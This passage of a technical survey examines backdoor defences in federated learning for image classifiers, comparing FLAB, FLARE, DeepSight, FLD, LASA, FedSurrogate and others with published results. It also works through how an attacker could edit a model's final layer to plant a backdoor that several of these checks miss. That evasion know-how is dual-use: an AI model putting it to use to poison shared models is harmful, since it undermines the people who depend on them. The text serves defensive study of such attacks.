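With 30 percent malicious clients, the bias check and robust learning rate each failed alone but worked together. The bias check probably removed enough attackers to keep the rest from reaching the level of agreement that robust learning rate requires. This dataset groups digits by writer, so the clients may differ more in handwriting than in their mix of labels. Clients with uneven label mixes would have been a harder test for a check that relies on labels.

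#### FLAB

*FLAB* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the bias gradient to guess the attacker's target class. It picks the class with the lowest gradient and scores the client by the distance between that gradient and the median gradient of the other classes. In the example with the untrained model, the poisoned client scores 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, which equals the share of examples it relabelled. The honest client with 55 percent of its data in class t also scores 0.5.

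In FLAB, the server splits the clients into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, then finds the most common candidate class among the high scorers. If classes tie, it drops the lowest scorer and recounts until one class leads. It then removes all updates that point to this class. The attackers all share one target, while honest clients' largest classes vary, so more attackers make the target easier to identify. Unlike most other defences, FLAB doesn't need an honest majority.

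Wang and colleagues tested FLAB on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data (α = 1), varying the share of malicious clients from 5 to 80 percent. The backdoor success rate averaged between 2 and 4 percent under FLAB, compared with 29 to 73 percent under FLAME. With 80 percent malicious clients, FLAB's accuracy was 63 percent, compared with 68 percent for plain averaging. FLAB also kept the backdoor success rate low when they made the class mixes more uneven.

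They also compared biases with weights on handwritten digits, and the biases identified the target more often.

| Share of examples poisoned (%) | Rounds with target identified, biases (%) | Rounds with target identified, weights (%) | Backdoor success rate, biases (%) | Backdoor success rate, weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 66 | 36 | 0.7 | 65.7 |
| 20 | 83 | 55 | 0.4 | 68.2 |
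| 30 | 100 | 81 | 0.2 | 6.7 |

The gradient formula helps explain this, because the weight gradient is the bias gradient multiplied by the embedding and so varies with the images as well as the labels. The set-up also favoured FLAB. Each client computed one gradient from a single batch, so the server could infer the label mix more directly than in ordinary federated averaging, where each update combines many steps.

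FLAB removes some honest clients by design, because its procedure always ends with a leading class and so rejects at least one update per round, even if nobody is attacking. Without an attack, these rejections lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Wang and colleagues argue that the loss is small because the removed clients have unbalanced data, but for the same reason accuracy may drop mainly on the classes that those clients hold.

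The method fails when the attacker hardly changes the label mix. Wang and colleagues tried one attack that adds the trigger to images of 3s without changing their labels, and another that relabels only 7s as 3s, and FLAB stopped neither. In the untrained-model example, relabelling every 7 as a 3 gives a score of only 0.1, while a typical honest client would score about 0.23 with α = 1 because its largest class is well above the median.

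### Is the final layer the most abnormal one?

*DeepSight*, by Rieger and colleagues, analyses the output layer because its parameters reveal the labels. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the claim that a malicious model's final fully connected layer is much more abnormal than its other fully connected layers, but *DeepSight* made no such comparison. If supported, the claim would be a strong argument for inspecting the final layer first.

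The *FTA* paper also reports that the last fully connected layer holds 98 percent of all parameters in a simple convolutional network and 62 percent in ResNet-18. Neither figure fits an output layer. In the small network that Zhuang and colleagues tested, the layer before the output holds 98 percent of the parameters, and the output layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 holds about 0.05 percent. ResNet-18 also has only one fully connected layer, so it has no others to compare.

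Qiao and colleagues' attack shows how the trace can shrink. They train a generator to make triggers that give poisoned images features similar to those of the target class, t. If the model already gives such an image a 90 percent probability of being in t, the image's gradient for the bias of t is only −0.1, compared with nearly −1 for an image that the model confidently assigns to another class. The 45 relabelled examples in the table would then contribute −0.045 to the average gradient for that bias instead of −0.45.

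### Edits that leave no label trace

All these signals come from training on altered labels, so an attacker who edits the final layer directly need not produce them. The smallest edit that flips an answer, derived earlier, changes two rows of W and can leave every bias at its honest value, so a check on the biases alone would miss it. FedGrad's row totals don't change if the edit's positive and negative entries cancel within each row. DeepSight's energies add up absolute changes, so they do respond to such an edit, but a small one may only make a client look as though it had somewhat more data from the two classes. A partial-layer attack that submits an honestly trained final layer leaves no trace in that layer.

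For every example, the values p_k − y_k sum to zero across the classes, so with plain stochastic gradient descent the changes to the biases also sum to zero, as do the changes to each column of W. A server can check this without knowing anything about the client's data, and an attacker who adds a vector only to the target's row will fail the check. The smallest two-row edit passes because it subtracts from the true class's row exactly what it adds to the target's. Honest clients may also fail if they train with weight decay or with an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately.

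## What do comparisons of logits and embeddings show?

A backdoor may leave no suspicious pattern in the final layer's weights and biases, but it still has to change some of the model's answers. Several defences look for that change by running the same inputs, called probes, through every model the server receives and comparing the results. This measures a parameter change by its effect on the results. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, moves many parameters but doesn't affect the answers. A small edit to one row of W can change many answers, and the millions of parameters in other layers don't dilute that effect in the comparison.

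The server can compare embeddings, logits or the probabilities computed from the logits. The model computes the embedding before it reaches the final layer, so an attack that changes only that layer can show up in the logits and probabilities but not in the embedding.

### What a final-layer edit changes

Take two models, A and B, and one input. Their logits differ by

z_A − z_B = W_A(h_A − h_B) + (W_A − W_B)h_B + (b_A − b_B)

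The first term comes from the feature extractors and the other two from the final layers. A comparison of embeddings measures only h_A − h_B. In a final-layer-only attack, the malicious model has the same extractor as an honest one, so its embeddings are exactly those of an honest client. This holds for every probe, even one that contains the trigger. The logits, by contrast, change by

Δz = ΔW h + Δb

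However, this change can also be zero on clean probes. Suppose an embedding has only two entries, and the trigger adds 1 to the second one. The row of W for "dog" is (1, 0), the row for "cat" is (−1, 0), and both biases are zero. The attacker changes the cat row to (−1, 5).

| Input | Embedding | Dog score | Cat score before the edit | Cat score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | −2 |
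| Clean cat | (−2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dog with trigger | (2, 1) | 2 | −2 | 3 |

The edited model labels the triggered dog "cat". If every clean image has a zero in the second entry, the edited model's logits on those images match the honest model's exactly, no matter how many of them the server tests.

Real clean embeddings have at least a small component in most directions, so the server would usually find some difference. To see how much, let Σ be the average of hhᵀ over the probes. With the biases unchanged, the squared change in the logits, summed over the classes and averaged over the probes, is

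tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. A change to W therefore counts for more in directions where the probes' embeddings are large. Comparing the weights themselves treats all directions alike.

If a trigger shifts the embedding by a length of 1, the smallest edit that creates a margin of 4 adds a vector of length 2 to each of two rows of W. If clean embeddings typically have a component of 0.1 in the trigger's direction, this edit moves each of the two scores by only about 0.2 on a clean probe. An edit of the same size along a clean embedding of length 10 would move each score by 20. Clean probes are therefore poor at exposing a well-placed backdoor, even though they are good at exposing edits that harm ordinary accuracy.

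Honest clients' logits also vary because their data differ, and a shift of 0.2 could easily go unnoticed among these differences. A server could reduce this noise by computing the embeddings once with the global model and feeding them into every client's final layer. Any remaining differences in the logits would come only from W and b, which also vary among honest clients.

It can be unclear which quantity a defence uses, because "last-layer embedding" may mean either the vector that enters the final layer or the one that leaves it. An attack confined to the final layer changes only the vector that leaves it.

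### Comparing embeddings

The best-known defence of this kind is FLARE, which uses the vector that enters the final layer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *FLARE*, observed that a poisoned model's parameters can be very close to those of honest models while its embeddings still stand apart. FLARE turns this into a weight for each client:

1. The server runs about ten clean images through each client's model and records the embeddings.
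2. For each pair of clients, it computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of embeddings.
3. For each client, it finds the half of the clients with the smallest discrepancies and counts how often each client appears among these neighbours.
4. It converts client i's count, cᵢ, into the weight exp(cᵢ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ) and takes the weighted average of the updates.

The maximum mean discrepancy uses a kernel, a function that equals 1 for two identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The server adds together the average kernel value within each of the two sets of embeddings, then subtracts twice the average kernel value between the sets. The result is small when the sets overlap. It doesn't depend on which probe produced which embedding, so a model that swapped two probes' embeddings would look unchanged.

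FLARE counts neighbours because colluding attackers could submit nearly identical models to lower their average discrepancy. A client's weight grows exponentially with this count. One more appearance multiplies the weight by 2.7, and five more multiply it by 148, so a few clients can determine most of the average.

In a longer journal version of the paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested FLARE with ten clients, one of them malicious, on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and bowel-tissue slides. The attacker trained the whole model on the backdoor, with a penalty for moving away from the honest clients' average. Under FLARE, the backdoor success rate was zero in all six combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 52 to 100 percent under Krum. The rate stayed at 5 percent or less on non-IID clothing images, although each client still had at least eight of the ten classes.

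The protection weakened when about 30 percent of the clients were malicious. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random selection, which can produce a round with a malicious majority even when most clients are honest. If 15 of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, at least six of the ten are malicious in about 3 percent of rounds. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is about 46 percent.

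#### The assumption about the final layer

Wang and colleagues justify the use of embeddings with a bound. If two embeddings h₁ and h₂ pass through the same final layer, the resulting probability vectors q₁ and q₂ satisfy

||q₁ − q₂|| ≤ ||W|| ||h₁ − h₂||

Similar embeddings then guarantee similar predictions. To apply this to two clients, the paper assumes that their final-layer weights are very similar, because both start from the same model and train for only a few steps. An attacker who changes only the final layer violates this assumption. The embeddings are equal, so the right-hand side of the bound is zero, but the predictions can differ.

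The paper also tests an attacker who knows about FLARE and adds a penalty for embeddings that differ from the honest average. FLARE still kept the backdoor from working, even in the two of 20 rounds when it failed to give the malicious client a below-average weight. This attacker still trained the whole model, so avoiding detection conflicted with learning the backdoor. An attacker who edits only W and b avoids the penalty automatically.

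#### FLARE against layer-wise poisoning

In 2023, Zhuang and colleagues tested FLARE against their layer-wise attack, which poisons a few critical layers and fills the others with an average of honest models. They gave the server ten probe images per class. The table shows the average backdoor success rates in percent.

| Network and client data | Ordinary attack, FLARE | Layer-wise attack, FLARE | Layer-wise attack, plain averaging |
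|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, IID | 2.3 | 68.8 | 93.8 |
| VGG19, non-IID | 94.5 | 70.2 | 83.6 |
| ResNet-18, IID | 3.8 | 88.2 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-18, non-IID | 6.2 | 53.7 | 89.1 |
| Small network, IID | 0.1 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| Small network, non-IID | 1.5 | 78.2 | 78.8 |

FLARE stopped the ordinary attack in five of the six cases. In the sixth, VGG19 on non-IID data, the attack succeeded more often under FLARE than under plain averaging, where it worked on 75 percent of triggered images. The layer-wise attack worked in all six cases, and FLARE gave no protection against it in the small network.

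The small network should have been the easiest case for FLARE, since its one critical layer produces the embedding. The result suggests that probing with clean images is a large part of the problem. A poisoned layer can give triggered images a very different embedding while giving clean images nearly normal ones, and the attacker had also mixed this layer with honest ones. In ResNet-18, the critical layers included the final layer's weight matrix, and changes to that matrix do not affect the embedding.

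The uneven weights may have made the attack more damaging. Averaged honest layers are likely to produce embeddings near the middle of the honest clients' embeddings. The malicious client would then be a neighbour of many other clients and could receive far more than the tenth of the total weight it gets under plain averaging. The paper doesn't report the weights, so this is a guess.

Comparing embeddings can still expose attacks that comparing parameters misses. Zhuang and colleagues poisoned all the layers of ResNet-18 while penalizing distance from the global model. The backdoor got past FLAME, which compares parameters, but worked on only about 3 percent of triggered images under FLARE, which compares embeddings.

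#### Other comparisons inside the network

*FedCC* (2022) compares clients' penultimate layers using centred kernel alignment, a measure of whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Like FLARE, it doesn't examine the final layer, so it can't detect an attack that changes only that layer.

In CrowdGuard, clients test one another's models on their own data and look for unusual behaviour in the hidden layers. This gives the defence far more varied probes than a server could collect, but the probes are still clean. Clients also have to let others run their models. Hidden-layer outputs come before the final layer, so they have the same limitation as embeddings.

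### Comparing outputs on random inputs

DeepSight also compares the models' outputs. Rieger and colleagues assume that the server has no test images, so the server generates 20,000 random inputs instead. For each input and class, it divides the client model's probability by the global model's probability. It then averages these ratios over the inputs to get one number per class, called a division difference. The server repeats this with three sets of random inputs and groups clients whose numbers are similar.

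The idea is that training on many examples of one class raises that class's probability in general, even on meaningless inputs. If the client's logit for class i differs from the global model's by Δzᵢ, the ratio for that class is

exp(Δzᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Δzⱼ)

where pⱼ is the global model's probability for class j. Suppose the global model gives the target class a probability of 0.1 on every random input, and the attacker raises the target's bias by 1. The division difference is then 2.3 for the target and 0.85 for every other class, so the edit is easy to see.

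A more selective edit may leave most random inputs unaffected, but a few large ratios can dominate the average. If the target's probability is 0.001 and the edit raises its logit by 5, the ratio is about 129. If this happens on one random input in a hundred and the others don't change, the average is still about 2.3. But random inputs may not produce embeddings with a component in the trigger's direction. In the two-dimensional example, the server would find nothing if the extractor mapped every random input to the first axis.

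The 2022 paper tested how many poisoned models each part of DeepSight could catch alone, treating every model outside the main cluster as malicious. The table compares the division differences with the energies, which measure parameter changes in the final layer. Every row except the last is for malware detection on a smart weather station.

| Test | Caught by division differences (%) | Caught by final-layer energies (%) |
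|---|---|---|
| 50 percent of the client's data poisoned | 100 | 100 |
| 10 percent poisoned | 63 | 100 |
| Very low learning rate | 0 | 100 |
| Attacker penalises unusual division differences | 0 | 100 |
| Several evasion methods combined | 20 | 100 |
| Next-word prediction | 0 | 100 |

The zero for next-word prediction occurred because honest clients wrote about different things, so their outputs varied widely, while the poisoned models resembled one another. The clustering therefore treated the poisoned models as the majority. DeepSight avoids this mistake because it uses its count of trained labels, rather than cluster size, to assess clusters. The full filter caught every poisoned model in these tests.

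The attacker in the fourth row added a term to the training objective that kept the division differences close to an honest model's. The attack was still detectable from the final-layer parameters because the attacker had trained that layer on many poisoned labels. An attacker who edited the layer directly could try to avoid both signals, but Rieger and colleagues didn't test this.

### Searching for inputs on which the models disagree

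The server can keep changing the probes until they reveal a difference. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) borrows this idea from software testing, where programmers run several programs with the same purpose on the same input and look for disagreements.

Their server starts with about 20 clean images. For each class of image, it averages each model's predicted probabilities over the batch, compresses the results to two numbers per model and splits the models into two clusters. It then adjusts the pixels slightly to move the cluster centres further apart. After 20 such steps, it scores each client in the smaller cluster by the distance between the two centres, and each client in the larger one by a measure of that cluster's spread. The server averages these scores over the image classes and removes the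 outliers.

A search that moves the probes is better suited to detecting a selective edit than fixed clean probes are. In the two-dimensional example, moving an image's embedding from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5) raises the edited model's cat score by 2.5 and doesn't change the honest model's. Once the malicious model is in its own cluster, the search can amplify its disagreement with the honest models by moving the probes in the trigger's direction. But if the malicious model initially shares a cluster with honest models, the search may instead amplify a disagreement among honest models, such as one between clients with different classes.

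In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10, up to three of 50 clients were malicious, and the server selected ten clients per round. The attackers taught the model to label certain cars, such as green ones, as airplanes. With three attackers, the highest backdoor success rate after the model reached 85 percent accuracy was 15.5 percent under differential testing, 98.8 percent under MultiKrum and 96.8 percent under the coordinate-wise median. Differential testing caught every malicious update but also removed about 4 to 9 percent of honest ones, depending on the test.

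However, the malicious updates were unusually easy to detect. A lone attacker multiplied its update by ten to compensate for the averaging, and attackers in the same round divided this factor between them. Kim and colleagues didn't test a small edit or an attack on a few layers.

The results also depended heavily on the final step, in which the server finds outliers by measuring how far each score lies from the median, relative to a typical deviation. Kim and colleagues designed their own version of this rule. With one standard version instead, the server missed every malicious client, and with another it rejected 23 percent of the honest ones. So even when the adjusted images reveal a clear difference, the server may fail to act on it.

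The paper assumes that the server can query the clients' models without seeing their parameters. But to adjust the pixels, the server needs a measure of how each pixel affects each output, which is easy to calculate from the parameters. Without them, the server would have to estimate these effects by changing the inputs and querying the models again. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a simple estimate that changes one value at a time would take thousands of queries for each image, model and step.

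Trusted Aggregation, another defence, uses a small clean dataset to estimate the largest change that honest training is likely to make, and rejects clients whose changes exceed it. Such a limit can detect a final-layer edit only if the server measures the change after the final layer. The limit also has to allow for honest clients whose data differ from the server's.

### Which distance is hardest to fool?

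Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, compare several distances between models in outsourced training rather than federated learning. A customer sends the same data and training instructions to several cloud providers, some of which may insert a backdoor. Honest providers should return nearly the same model, apart from randomness in the training. Honest federated clients train on different data, so they have no common result to reproduce.

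The customer can measure the distance between two returned models in four ways:

- **Parameter distance** is based on the cosine between the two complete lists of weights.
- **Output distance** is based on the cosine between the models' outputs on clean test data.
- **Zest distance** compares the models' behaviour around a set of reference inputs. For each input, the customer hides random segments, records how the model's answers change and fits a simple linear model to them. The coefficients of these linear models together describe the network's behaviour.
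- **Centred kernel alignment** (CKA), also used in *FedCC*, compares the activations that the two models produce at one layer.

In the main test, eight of 16 providers were honest and the other eight each inserted a different backdoor. Of the 120 possible pairs of models, 28 were pairs of honest ones. The distances between honest models were small and almost equal, while those involving a backdoored model varied widely. The customer finds the tightest group of distances and checks whether enough of each model's distances fall within it. With the Zest distance, this method identified 99.6 percent of the malicious providers.

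All four distances could identify the honest group in ordinary tests, but the parameter distance failed against an attacker who kept the backdoored weights close to those of a clean model. Attackers couldn't evade detection by the Zest distance in this way, even when they knew all the reference inputs. Jia and colleagues prefer the Zest distance to the output distance because it needs less data.

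This test is much easier than one in federated learning because the honest models differ so little. The attackers also trained their backdoors into whole networks. A final-layer edit that acts only in the trigger's direction could leave the Zest distance almost unchanged, since partly hidden images don't contain the trigger.

CKA has a weakness that matters specifically for final-layer edits. Put one model's results in a matrix X and the other's in Y, with one row per probe, and subtract the average from each column. The linear version, which Jia and colleagues use, is

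CKA = ||XᵀY||² / (||XᵀX|| ||YᵀY||)

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm. A value of 1 means that the two models agree completely on which probes are alike. The measure doesn't change if the columns of Y trade places, which is useful for hidden neurons because their order has no meaning.

The class a model predicts depends on the order of its logit columns, which CKA ignores. If an attacker swaps the final-layer rows and biases for "cat" and "dog", the model's answers for the two classes trade places, but its logits still have a CKA of 1 with those of the unedited model. Changing only the biases also leaves CKA at 1, because the server subtracts each column's average. If X and Y contain embeddings instead, no final-layer edit changes CKA. Jia and colleagues apply CKA to the activations "resulting from the final layer", which could mean logits or embeddings.

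### What the server needs

These methods differ considerably in the data and computing time they require.

| Method | What it compares | Probes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | Embeddings | At least 7 clean images | 3.2 seconds for 10 clients, 28.3 seconds for 50 |
| Division differences | Probabilities | 20,000 random inputs, three times | 5.7 minutes for 100 word-prediction models |
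| Differential testing | Probabilities | About 20 clean images, which the server alters | 20 rounds of adjustment per image class |
| Replicated training with Zest | Outputs on partly hidden inputs | A set of reference inputs | Repeated training by several providers |

FLARE compares every pair of clients, which takes 45 comparisons for ten clients and 1,225 for 50, so its computation will eventually grow with the square of the number of clients. Computing the division differences takes only one pass per client and set of inputs. Rieger and colleagues note that the server could process the models in parallel, which would greatly reduce the time.

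Replicating training takes much more computation. If the customer divides the training into 45 equal stretches and has two extra providers each repeat the same five, the total amount of training rises by 22 percent. An attacker who manipulates a single step still has an 89 percent chance that nobody repeats the stretch containing it.

All the federated methods also require the server, or other clients, to run each client's model separately. Ordinary secure aggregation prevents this because it hides the individual updates. The server could still probe the combined model, but it couldn't compare clients or tell which one caused an unusual answer.

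## How do layer-by-layer checks work, and what have they caught?

A layer-by-layer check needs only the clients' updates, whereas running every client's model on test inputs takes time and suitable data. The server scores each client separately in each layer, so honest parameters elsewhere in the network can't dilute a change in one layer. It then has to combine the scores into a decision, and for an attack on a single layer, how it combines them matters as much as the scores themselves. Suppose a client's final layer looks very unusual and its 61 other layers look normal. One server might accept the client because most of its layers look normal, another might discard only the final layer, and a third might never examine that layer.

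### Counting unusual layers

In Federated Layer Detection (FLD), the server rejects a client if enough of its layers look unusual. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD*, describe three steps:

1. In each layer, the server gives every client an outlier score. The score compares the client's distance from its neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own neighbours, so it reflects how densely the clients are packed.
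2. The server finds the median score for the layer and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median. It flags a client's layer if the score is at least three MADs from the median in either direction.
3. It rejects the client if at least half of the client's layers have flags.

Lin and colleagues use medians because a few extreme scores would pull an average towards themselves and make the outliers look less extreme.

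FLD worked well against attacks that change the whole model. In the main test, two of the ten clients in each round trained on backdoored data with a penalty for unusual updates. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate was 97 percent without a defence, 91 percent under Bulyan, 14 percent under Krum, 7 percent under FLAME and zero under FLD. Accuracy under FLD was 89.0 percent, compared with 89.6 percent without an attack. FLD also reduced the backdoor success rate of *A Little Is Enough*, the attack by Baruch and colleagues, from 91 percent to zero. It did worst against an edge-case backdoor, which still worked 7 percent of the time.

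FLD is poorly suited to catching partial-layer attacks because it requires flags on half the layers. In ResNet-18, which has 62 layers, it would need 31 flags, but a simple trigger has only about four critical layers. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the server would flag about 4 percent of honest layers by chance, so a client with ten poisoned layers would collect about 12 flags. A client that changed only the final layer would collect about four, even if that layer's score were extreme.

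(FLD can also run under encryption. The server adds the same random number to a given parameter in every client's model, and a second party computes the scores from the disguised values. The distances between clients don't change, so neither do the scores. The second party can still see the differences between clients, though.)

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation*, use a more flexible count in their defence, FedRoLa. In each round, the server picks some of the layers and gives every client a similarity score in each. Malicious clients tend to have high scores, so for each layer the server starts with a cut-off of 0.9 and lowers it in steps of 0.1 until it flags at least one client, ignoring any result that would flag half of the clients or more. It then looks for clients flagged in all the selected layers. If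 it finds none, it looks for clients flagged in all but one, and so on down to a single layer. The clients it finds get less weight in the average.

One unusual layer can be enough under this rule. But the search stops as soon as it finds anyone, so an attacker with one flag would be missed if an honest client happened to have two. The server might also not pick the final layer in that round.

Yan and colleagues report that, across their tests, FedRoLa caught 92.8 percent of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 6.4 percent of honest ones. Existing defences averaged 67.3 and 33.4 percent, respectively. The gains in accuracy were smaller. Averaged over five untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the better version of FedRoLa reached 60.7 percent accuracy, compared with 59.7 percent for FLTrust and 57.1 for MultiKrum.

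Yan and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence, FedRoLa. The attack pushes the model as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping the malicious update about as similar to honest updates as honest updates are to one another. FedRoLa caught only 71 percent of these malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 52 percent on CIFAR-100, though the model's accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than under the strongest earlier attack.

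### Discarding or damping single layers

*Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) describes LASA, a method that lets a server discard one layer of a client's update and keep the rest. The server first sets the smallest 30 percent of the entries in each update to zero. Then, for each layer, it measures the length of each client's update and the share of its nonzero entries that are positive. If either value is too far from the median across clients, the server leaves that client out of the average for that layer.

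This approach suits an attack on only the final layer, since the client's other layers are unaltered and the server can use them. But the two measures don't detect every change. Reversing the sign of every entry in an update's final layer leaves the layer's length the same. If 52 percent of the entries were positive before, 48 percent are positive afterwards, which is unlikely to stand out.

The limits are also strict. On CIFAR-10, the server lets each measure deviate by at most one standard deviation. If the two measures were independent and normally distributed, this would discard about 53 percent of honest layers when nobody attacks. Discarding that many would have lowered accuracy only slightly on IID data, where it was 89.0 percent under LASA and 89.7 percent under plain averaging without an attack.

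Xu and colleagues tested LASA against eight untargeted attacks, ranging from random noise to updates that stay close to honest ones. The table shows average accuracy (%) on IID data when a quarter of the clients are malicious. SignGuard is a whole-update defence that also uses lengths and signs.

| Dataset | MultiKrum | SignGuard | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.2 | 87.4 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.0 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
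| CIFAR-100 | 40.8 | 61.2 | 63.6 |

On CIFAR-10, most of LASA's lead over SignGuard came from the three simplest attacks. Against each of the five more sophisticated ones, the gap was less than one point. LASA's advantage was larger on very uneven data (α = 0.1), where its accuracy under one of the stronger attacks was 56.0 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for SignGuard.

LASA needs both its length filter and its sign filter. On handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 84 to 40 percent under one attack with only the length filter, and from 84 to 68 percent under random noise with only the sign filter. Setting the small entries to zero added only 0.1 points to average accuracy across six tests.

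LEGATO, an earlier defence by Varma, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *LEGATO*, assigns weights to layers without judging clients at all. The server keeps the clients' last ten gradients. For each layer, it measures how much the combined size of the clients' gradients, relative to the size of their whole gradients, varies from round to round. A steadier layer gets a higher weight w, between 0 and 1. The server then replaces each client's gradient in that layer with

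w × (current gradient) + (1 − w) × (average of the client's past gradients)

and averages the results over all clients. This smooths out random noise but does little against a patient attacker. The two weights add up to one, so a client that sends the same malicious change every round eventually gets the full effect it would have under plain averaging. Varma and colleagues also found that later layers tended to be steadier, so LEGATO would damp a sudden change in the final layer less than one in an early layer.

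The 2021 tests of LEGATO covered only two attacks. In one, four of 25 clients sent random noise. With moderate noise and only one class of digits per client, LEGATO was more accurate than Krum and the coordinate-wise median. With stronger noise, it was only slightly better than the median, and only late in training. In the other, 11 of 25 clients sent the honest average multiplied by −0.001. This defeated Krum because the malicious updates were identical, but it barely affects plain averaging, because the result keeps the direction of the honest average and 56 percent of its length.

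### Finding the informative layers first

In FedSurrogate, the server chooses the layers to inspect in each round by measuring how much the clients disagree. Abacha and colleagues expect a backdoor to cause disagreement in the layers that carry it, since malicious clients push those layers towards the trigger and honest clients don't. For N clients, with Δᵢ(ℓ) as client i's update in layer ℓ, the divergence of the layer is

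d(ℓ) = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(Δᵢ(ℓ), Δⱼ(ℓ))]

This is the average cosine distance over all pairs of clients. The selection then works as follows:

1. The server divides each layer's divergence by the median divergence of all layers, so a typical layer has a value of 1.
2. In the general rule, a layer is critical if its value exceeds 1 + σ × MAD, where the MAD is that of the normalised values and σ sets the sensitivity. In the experiments, the server simply took the five layers with the highest values.
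3. It joins each client's updates for the selected layers into one vector and clusters the clients by the angles between these vectors.
4. It provisionally trusts the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients, and treats everyone else as a suspect.

To see when this would select the final layer, suppose that honest updates have a cosine of 0.5 with one another in every layer, so all divergences are 0.5. If four of 20 clients reverse their final-layer updates, their cosine with honest clients becomes −0.5, which raises the layer's divergence to 0.84 and its normalised value to 1.67. With only one malicious client, the value would be 1.2. A layer in which honest clients disagree slightly more, with an average cosine of 0.4, would also have a value of 1.2, so the measure can't distinguish a lone attacker from ordinary disagreement.

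In practice, the server may select the final layer anyway, because honest clients with non-IID data often differ most there. But the clustering would then have to separate an attacker from varied honest clients. Dilution can also return on a smaller scale if the server selects both the final layer and a much larger one and joins them into one vector. One large convolutional layer in ResNet-18 has 2.4 million parameters, while the final layer has 5,130, so the larger layer may dominate the angle.

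#### Correcting the first guess

Clustering alone wrongly flags many honest clients, so FedSurrogate adds a second stage. The server computes the cosine between the average update and each client's deviation from the average model, using a fixed set of later layers that includes the final one. It averages this score over the rounds, then flags trusted clients with unusually high scores and clears flagged clients with low scores. The paper's text describes high scores as a sign of honesty, which contradicts this procedure. The procedure matches FedGrad, where a high value of the same cosine suggests an attack.

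For each remaining suspect, the server replaces the critical layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the resulting model a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for a trusted client. This preserves what the suspect learned in its other layers. But if the server catches an attacker and didn't select the poisoned layer as critical, that layer still enters the average at the reduced weight.

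#### Results

In the main tests, four of 20 clients were malicious and poisoned 30 percent of their data. Abacha and colleagues used three backdoor attacks: a centralised one in which each attacker uses the full trigger, a distributed one that splits the trigger among the attackers, and Neurotoxin, which changes parameters that honest clients rarely update. Across four image datasets, FedSurrogate caught 98.8 to 100 percent of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 1.1 to 9.1 percent of honest ones. The backdoor success rate stayed below 2.1 percent.

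The table gives averages over the three attacks on non-IID data, with the range for the share of honest clients flagged. All figures are percentages. AlignIns is a defence that compares the directions and signs of updates.

| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy | Backdoor success rate | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging | 90.1 | 81.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | 83.3 | 1.8 | 31.9 |
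| CIFAR-10 | FedGrad | 81.7 | 33.9 | 54.2–98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlignIns | 87.6 | 60.7 | 40.3–42.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedSurrogate | 87.7 | 1.8 | 5.2–9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain averaging | 69.8 | 76.6 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | FLAME | 56.8 | 0.3 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | FedGrad | 55.0 | 33.5 | 43.1–100 |
| CIFAR-100 | AlignIns | 65.4 | 0.2 | 6.2–28.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | FedSurrogate | 66.7 | 0.2 | 2.3–7.9 |

FLAME, a whole-update check, stopped these backdoors as well as FedSurrogate did, but the two defences differed in how many honest clients they rejected. FLAME rejected 31 to 32 percent of them on all four datasets, which is about what we would expect if it kept the smallest cluster it allows. With 20 clients, that cluster has 11 members. If all 11 are honest, FLAME rejects the other five of the 16 honest clients, or 31 percent.

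FedGrad's results show the risk of relying on the final layer alone. On both CIFAR datasets, it caught every malicious client in the centralised and distributed attacks. Under Neurotoxin, it caught only 1 percent of malicious clients and flagged nearly all the honest ones. It may have misclassified the malicious group as the honest one.

Abacha and colleagues also tested three attacks designed to evade inspection. The first is the layer-wise attack by Zhuang and colleagues. The second trains the backdoor while keeping each layer's direction close to that of an honest update. The third poisons only the four layers of ResNet-18 in which malicious and honest updates already have the most similar directions. The table shows the results for FedSurrogate in percent.

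| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy | Backdoor success rate | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Layer-wise | 84.7 | 1.1 | 95.5 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar directions | 87.5 | 1.3 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Four similar layers | 87.6 | 2.5 | 99.8 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Layer-wise | 63.8 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar directions | 66.8 | 0.3 | 100 | 2.8 |
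| CIFAR-100 | Four similar layers | 66.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 1.2 |

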